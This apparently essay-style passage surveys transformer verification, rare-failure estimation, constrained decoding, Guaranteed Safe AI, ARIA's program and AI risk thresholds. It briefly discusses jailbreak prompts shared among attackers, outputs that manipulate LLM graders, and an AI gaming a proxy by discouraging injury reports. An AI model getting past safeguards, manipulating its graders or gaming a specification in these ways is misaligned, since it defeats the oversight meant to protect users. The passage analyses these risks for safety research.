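Language models are *transformers*, which are harder to verify than the networks in most of the earlier examples. An ordinary layer multiplies changing inputs by fixed weights, but *attention*, the step that combines information from different tokens, multiplies changing numbers by each other. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) identified this multiplication as one of the main obstacles to verification.

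Suppose a verifier needs a lower limit on xy, where x and y can each be anything from 1 to 3. It can replace the product with the linear bound

xy ≥ x + y − 1,

which is exact when either number is 1. At x = y = 2, the bound gives 3 although the product is 4. If the range is half as wide, from 1.5 to 2.5, the corresponding bound at the same point is 3.75, so the error shrinks from 1 to 0.25. Bounds like this are therefore good only for very small regions, and their errors build up from layer to layer. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) proposes tighter bounds, but describes the verification of transformers as still at a very early stage.

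The two vision transformers in the 2026 competition had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their makers deliberately kept them shallow and narrow, and the properties allowed each pixel to change by just 1/255.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses much larger networks, including BERT-tiny, with 4.4 million parameters, and the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million. For GPT-2, it verifies which of the 50,257 tokens the model predicts next, but only under tiny numerical perturbations. It also reports a soundness violation in one setting, so a "proved" result there is not reliable. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the verifier CORA to individual *blocks*, the repeated groups of layers that make up a transformer. Verification took about 1.4 minutes per block for each sample, or roughly 17 minutes per sample for the 12 blocks of GPT-2. These separate proofs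 combine into a proof about the whole model only if each block's proof covers every output the previous block can produce.

Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, who also work on the verifier NeuralSAT, presented *ZonoGPT* in September 2026. They describe it as a step toward enclosing sets of values in a way that suits large GPT models.

Verification is limited by how much of the input may change, as well as by the number of parameters. The competition also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, more than the smallest GPT-2, but some of its properties allowed only a single pixel to change. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) treats GPU memory as the practical limit on network size, and uses techniques from the training of large models to divide the work among several GPUs.

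The largest language models with public weights have a trillion parameters or more, at least 8,000 times as many as the smallest GPT-2. The properties that can be proved are also far from what users care about. Proving that one token stays the same under a tiny perturbation does not show that the token was right or that the rest of the answer is safe. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 runs of the model, and each new token changes the input to the next run.

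### Estimating how often a bad output occurs

Developers who can't prove that a bad output never occurs can still estimate its rate. They need a fixed distribution of prompts, fixed model settings, and a definition of "bad" that someone can apply to each output. If the model then answers 3 million independently drawn prompts without a bad output, developers can use the formula for failure-free trials to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. A test that allows one bad output needs 4.7 million prompts to support the same conclusion.

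A rate of one bad output in a million may still be too high. A service that answers 100 million prompts a day could produce 100 bad outputs a day at that rate. Showing that it produces at most one a day on average would take about 300 million test prompts.

Repeating prompts is not a good substitute for testing more of them. Suppose a developer runs each of 3,000 prompts 1,000 times, and one prompt in 2,000 always triggers the bad output. There is a 22% chance that none of the 3,000 prompts triggers it, in which case the developer would see 3 million clean outputs from a model whose failure rate is 500 times the limit.

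We can sometimes calculate an output's probability without waiting for the model to produce it. If a model gives the three tokens of an output probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 in turn, it produces that output on average once in 100,000 runs. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) uses such probabilities to check a small GPT-2 that turns the description of a part into an ordered list of operations. The method measures the total probability of lists that break the rules of the field. This can reveal errors missed by an accuracy test that always takes the most likely token. But the method needs exact rules, and a chatbot has far too many possible harmful answers to list them and add up their probabilities.

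Another approach is *importance sampling*, which draws risky prompts more often than they occur in use and then corrects for this. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a certain rare word, and the model gives a bad output half the time when the word is present and never otherwise. If a tester includes the word in half of 1,000 test prompts, about 250 outputs will be bad. The word is 500,000 times as common in the test as in use, so each bad output counts as 1/500,000 of one. The estimated rate is (250 / 500,000) / 1,000, or one in 2 million, which matches the true rate.

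*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate how often a transformer with one to four layers ranks a particular token first. The probabilities ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Importance sampling did best, and all the methods beat plain sampling with the same computing budget. However, a test aimed at one rare word that triggers bad outputs can miss a second one the tester doesn't know about, and the estimate will then be too low but still look precise.

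In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere estimated the probability of a bad output for each prompt in a sample. They then studied how the highest probability grew with the number of prompts, and extrapolated to larger numbers. As an invented example, suppose the riskiest of 1,000 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad output, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10 million has a one-in-100 chance.

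The forecasts covered up to about 1,000 times as many queries as the sample, for behaviors such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. They can warn a developer about problems that an ordinary-sized test would miss. But they are not upper limits, because nothing guarantees that the pattern continues beyond the sample. For example, a prompt written in a cipher might work in a way that none of the sampled prompts did.

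### When users attack and models grade

Like the failure limits in earlier sections, these estimates do not cover an attacker, who chooses prompts instead of drawing them at random. An attacker who finds a prompt that works can post it online for others to copy. An attacker can also keep repeating a prompt that rarely produces a bad output. If it does so once in 10,000 tries on average, 10,000 tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

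Testers can usefully include known attacks in the distribution, but the resulting rate applies only to that mix of attacks, and people will invent new ones in response to the model's defenses.

Judging each output is the other weak point. People can't read 3 million answers, so developers often use a second model as a grader. Suppose the grader flags none of the 3 million answers. In a separate test, it detected 95 of 100 known bad outputs, which means, at 95% confidence, that it detects at least 90% of such outputs. Together, the two results limit the rate of bad outputs to about 1.1 in a million. The confidence in this limit is 90% because either result could be wrong.

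That is a small correction, but it holds only if the 100 known examples are like the bad outputs the model would produce. A grader that recognizes crude weapon-making instructions may miss a subtle security flaw in code. If the grader and the model had similar training, they may have the same blind spots. An output can also contain text that manipulates the grader into approving it.

False alarms are also a practical problem. If the grader wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, people will have to review about 3,000 answers. Running the same grader on them again would save time, but testers measuring the grader's accuracy would have to count any bad answer it then clears as a miss.

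### Guarantees built around the model

One can also leave the model unverified and restrict what the rest of the system accepts from it. In *constrained decoding*, a program removes every token that can't lead to an output with the required form, then picks from the remaining tokens using the model's probabilities. Suppose a customer service model may reply only with "escalate", or with "refund" and a whole number of dollars from 0 to 50. After "refund 5", the program allows only a 0 or the end of the reply.

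If this program is correct, no prompt can produce a refund of $51. The proof holds for a model of any size and requires no knowledge of its weights. But it covers only the form of the output. The customer may not deserve the refund, and a fraudster could request $50 a thousand times unless another rule limits the total. If the format also includes a free-text explanation, the explanation can contain almost anything.

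Restricting tokens can also make the answers worse. Suppose a model starts its output with A 90% of the time and with B 10%. All outputs that start with B have the required form, but only 1% of those that start with A do. If we discarded invalid outputs and tried again, about 92% of the accepted ones would start with B. Removing invalid tokens at each step still produces outputs that start with A 90% of the time, then forces the model into a continuation it would rarely have produced. The output can also hit a length limit before it is complete, so the system needs a safe response for that case.

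When the output is computer code, a checker can enforce correctness as well as form. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) describes such checks for model-written programs that run on graphics processors. The method uses Lean, a proof assistant, and VerCors, a program verifier, and accounts for single-precision arithmetic instead of assuming ideal real numbers. It found programs that passed conventional tests but computed the wrong thing. As with Murray's AI-assisted proofs, nobody has to trust the model that wrote the code.

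The proofs apply only when the program's inputs meet stated conditions. They also treat functions such as exponentials as unknown, so they do not show how accurately the processor calculates those functions.

Someone also has to write a complete specification. If the specification requires only that a program return a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list passes. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input fixes that. But nobody can write a complete specification for a tactful letter to a landlord, so a checker could enforce the letter's length or format but not its tact.

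## Advanced AI: proposed limits on the probability of catastrophe

Any harm from a language model's answer usually comes from what people do with it, so a condition on the text alone can't fully capture whether the answer is harmful. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose guarantees about consequences instead. They worry about future AI that could help someone build a biological weapon or act against human interests on its own. They want developers of such systems to show that the risk is below a limit chosen by society, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must.

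### A guarantee about consequences

The proposal has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of what would happen after each possible output of the AI. The *safety specification* states which consequences are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. In the notation of the first section, such a limit could read:

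for every x in X and every M in W, the probability of harm after output f(x), according to M, is at most p\*.

W is a set of world models because nobody knows exactly how the world works. Each model assigns probabilities where there is good data. Without good data, the set includes every possibility the modelers can't rule out, and the property has to hold for all of them. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier checks each output before anyone acts on it.

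Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | 0: none, only assumptions implicit in the training data; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physics; 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
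| Specification (levels 0–7) | 0: none; 1: the intuitions of human judges; 2: plain language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: handwritten rules for limited properties; 4: logic that uses neural networks to recognize some human concepts; 5: AI-written parts that people have audited | 6: handwritten rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything people might want in any context |
| Verifier (levels 0–10) | 0: none; 1–3: ad hoc, standardized or randomized tests | 4–5: automated search for failures; 6–7: a search that would eventually cover every input | 8: a known limit on what the search has missed so far; 9: a proved limit on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

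They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier is at level 8 or above. The ACAS Xu proofs used a verifier at about level 9, but their specifications were at level 3, and they did not model the flight. Bak and Tran's analysis of whole encounters added a handwritten world model in which sensors were perfect and the intruder flew straight.

### Screening orders for DNA

One of the paper's eight examples concerns the synthesis of DNA and similar molecules. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxic chemicals and to accept those with beneficial uses. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. An AI "bioengineering agent" checks whether the risk from each sequence is below a cautious limit.

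The paper gives no numbers, so suppose the limit is one in a million per order. For a familiar gene, the world models' estimates of the probability of harm might range from one in a billion to one in 10 million, and the system accepts the order. For a gene unlike any known one, the estimates might range from one in a billion to one in 100. The system has to reject this order, although the gene is probably harmless. If it rejected everything unfamiliar, it would be safe but would block much of the research it is supposed to allow.

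A customer could also order a dangerous gene in ten harmless-looking pieces from ten companies. Each piece would pass unless the world model covered the customer's other orders and what the customer could assemble from them. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, which would be hard to do in this case.

They also mention a much easier goal, a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the machine only has to refuse sequences on a fixed list, the proof concerns its software and hardware and requires no theory of disease. But the guarantee doesn't cover pathogens that aren't on the list.

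### Can anyone trust the world model?

A verifier can show that a conclusion follows from a world model, but not that the model is true. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that software could rarely get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, where engineers had a guarantee about the onboard software but not about the landing.

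Biology may be the hardest case for such proposals. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that they would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that about 40% of human RNA is still unknown.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much an imperfect model can weaken a safety proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most w at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − w)ⁿ. For w = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 37%. Raising it to 99% requires w to be about 1 in 100,000. The true probability of safety may be higher, because an error in the model need not cause harm. But w has to be estimated from observation or expert judgment, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

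Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough to prove that it will stay below 60. Such a cautious model also doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions.

This works well for many machines, but the more possibilities a model allows, the less anyone can prove with it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behavior by listing possible reactions and checking the specification against each. If the list includes every way a person might react to a paragraph of advice, almost no advice will meet the specification. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a cautious but useful model of human psychology, and another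 called the general idea "risible".

Ammann also proposes monitoring the system in use and switching to a simpler backup if reality departs from the model. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks the model, so the second commenter was mistaken to object that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. Switching to a backup can stop a robot arm, but it can't undo every action, such as sending a DNA sequence to a customer.

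Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must itself be able to predict the world, so accurate world models must be possible. But a model that lets an attacker find one working plan may not be accurate enough for a safety proof, which has to cover every way that things could go wrong. Their stronger argument is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

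### Writing down what counts as harm

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifying harm is difficult. A specification for a chatbot could forbid advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful, but nobody can reliably determine what a network believes.

A measurable substitute for harm may stop tracking harm once an AI optimizes for it. If a specification limits the number of injuries that users report, an AI could satisfy it by discouraging reports. A specification therefore has to be more accurate for a capable planner than for a simple controller.

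Specifying the behavior of the whole system instead of one component can help. Nobody can define "pedestrian" exactly for a detector, but "the car does not hit anything" is much clearer. Similarly, a catastrophe such as a thousand deaths is easier to define than harmful advice. The specification still has to define which deaths count as caused by the AI, and over what period.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI program

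The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its *Safeguarded AI* program, which has a budget of £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. The program's first director was David Dalrymple, the lead author of the proposal. He wanted to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper", by showing that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees.

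In November 2025, the program canceled its machine-learning phase. ARIA (2025) explained that ordinary frontier models would probably soon have many of the abilities the phase was meant to develop. Ammann has since taken over as director. In May 2026, she described a new plan in *Safeguarded AI* that moves the £18 million set aside for machine learning to open-source tools for AI-assisted proofs. She also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the program would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

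ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. Apart from work on containing AI agents, these projects use AI to secure other systems rather than limiting what an AI might do. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly supports using AI to produce verified software, but he doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

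The program still includes neural networks. Ammann writes that it may be infeasible to prove directly that a network keeps a power grid stable, and suggests looking for a *certificate* instead. Suppose x is the grid's deviation from its target frequency. If x² falls by at least 10% at every step from every allowed state, the deviation must die out, so a verifier only needs to check single steps rather than every long sequence of them. In a real grid the right quantity is much harder to find than x², but an AI can search for it and a separate program can check the result. The certificate still depends on the model of the grid.

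### Proofs became much cheaper in 2026

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The company's AI, Claude, wrote the proof's 13 million lines in 11 days, working largely by itself.

A month later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026), the proofs total 180 million lines. By comparison, experts had needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, a single operating system kernel.

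Claude's no-crash proofs cover 239 test programs and inputs smaller than 64 MB, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The property proved for each is that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. An image library could satisfy this property and still display the wrong picture. The world model is a mathematical description of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

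These proofs are about software, where programmers write most lines of code for a reason that a proof can use. For example, a line that checks the length of a list before reading from it prevents a memory error. Developers can't trace a trained network's weights to such reasons or fix its mistakes one at a time, as the section on runway signs explained. Users also keep finding prompts that get around language models' safeguards, so many properties that people want from these models are false at present and can't be proved.

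A proof about the software that runs a network also guarantees little about the network's answers. Claude could prove that a program multiplies a model's matrices without a memory error, and the model could still explain how to make a toxin. Software proofs can still limit an AI from outside, for example by showing that an agent can't open files beyond its own folder. Even then, a flaw can lie outside the proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes tests of a verified compression program that revealed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language the program was written in.

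The growth of AI-written proofs therefore answers one objection to Guaranteed Safe AI, that the proofs would take too much expert labor. It does much less to answer the other two, because someone still has to decide what to prove and whether the world model is true. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modeling. AI can help with those too, by suggesting specifications or finding cases where two of them differ, but a computer can't check the result against people's intentions the way it checks a proof.

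### Choosing an acceptable risk

Even a perfect verifier would need a value for p\*. Max Tegmark, another co-author of the proposal, argues in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that human-level AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally set the limits by collective deliberation, but don't propose a number.

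Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, looked at how other industries choose risk limits. Some regulators study the risks that people already accept, such as those of driving. Most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and few have worked out costs and benefits systematically.

| Risk | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
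| Death of a member of the public, UK nuclear industry | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 1 in a million per plant-year |
| 1,000 deaths, UK transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in a million per year |
| 1,000 deaths, Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in a billion per year | 1 in 100 billion per year |

The British and Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000. Some of the gap may exist because the limits cover different things, but a regulator looking for a precedent for AI could defend almost any number in between. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is also hard to apply to AI, which has no obvious equivalent of a flight hour.

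Between the two limits, many regulators require risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Developers have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next step is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing a million people, or ten expected deaths a year. A safeguard that halves the risk prevents five expected deaths a year. If a regulator values preventing a death at $10 million, the benefit is $50 million a year. If "grossly disproportionate" means ten times the benefit, the developer has to adopt the safeguard unless it costs more than $500 million a year.

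Cost-benefit analysis can also set the limit itself. Maritime regulators borrowed aviation's ratio of benefit to deaths, using company revenue to measure benefit. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss much of AI's benefit, such as fundamental scientific advances. The limit could also be too loose, which seems at least as serious a problem. If AI saved 200,000 lives a year through better medicine, a simple comparison of expected deaths would permit a 1% annual chance of killing 10 million people, many of whom would never have agreed to the trade.

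### From deaths per year to a single attack

Many regulators limit each person's annual risk of death from an activity to one in a million. For a world population of 8 billion, that allows 8,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing by the number of deaths in one event gives the allowed frequency of such events:

| Deaths per event | Allowed frequency |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 per year |
| 1 million | 1 in 125 years |
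| 8 billion | 1 in a million years |

Nobody would accept eight AI disasters a year with 1,000 deaths each, which is why regulators set separate, stricter limits for events that kill many people at once. Suppose a developer adopts the upper British limit, so that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 per year to the probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Suppose also that 20 people a year seriously seek the model's help with such an attack, and that full help would make the difference between failure and success for one in 50 of them. If the safeguards fail for a fraction q of attackers, the limit requires

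20 × q × 1/50 ≤ 1/10,000,

so q can be at most 1 in 4,000. If each attacker makes 100 independent attempts to get past the safeguards, they may fail in about 1 in 400,000 attempts. By the formula for failure-free trials, it would take about 1.2 million clean trials to show this with 95% confidence.

But attackers' attempts, like the video frames in the runway example, are not independent. If someone publishes a prompt that works, all 20 attackers can use it, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 33%. The probability that such a prompt becomes available in a given year would have to be below about 1 in 3,300. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that ChatGPT was tested for months before its release, yet users got around its precautions within a day.

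The scope of the limit also matters, because separate risks add up. If ten developers were each allowed a 1 in 10,000 probability of catastrophe, the total could reach 1 in 1,000. US regulators dealt with a similar problem in rocket launches by replacing separate limits for debris, toxic release and blast with one limit on their combined risk.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The limit of 1 in 10,000 is a *risk threshold* because it combines a probability with a severity. A *capability threshold* is instead an ability, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon, that requires extra safeguards once a model has it.

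By the same calculation, a model with no safeguards (q = 1) may make the difference for at most 1 in 200,000 attackers. A developer would need to add safeguards before its model became more helpful to attackers than that. Nobody can measure such a small effect directly, so developers test whether the model can complete relevant tasks and treat success as a warning sign.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Their main reason is that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. Companies would also have an incentive to produce low estimates. This is sensible for now, but a capability threshold set without a risk estimate does not show how much danger remains once the safeguards are in place.

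### Thresholds in use in late 2026

Laws mostly use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, uses 10²⁶. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but it sets no numerical probability and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Compute is becoming a worse guide to which models need scrutiny. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

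Developers mainly use capability thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no maximum probability for it. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI progress.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

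| Threshold | What it measures | Is it a probability? |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear limits | annual risk of death | yes |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | probability of breaking the specification | yes, but with no number yet |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | training compute | no |
| California's SB 53 | training compute and size of harm | no |
| OpenAI's framework | capabilities | no |
| Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress | observed or expected acceleration | no |

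In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for acceleration. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Acting on a forecast makes sense if safeguards take time to prepare, since waiting for proof could mean acting too late. But "expected" could mean a 20% chance or a 90% chance. If the company published how likely an outcome must be to count as expected, and the date by which it expects the acceleration, outsiders could later check how accurate its forecasts were.
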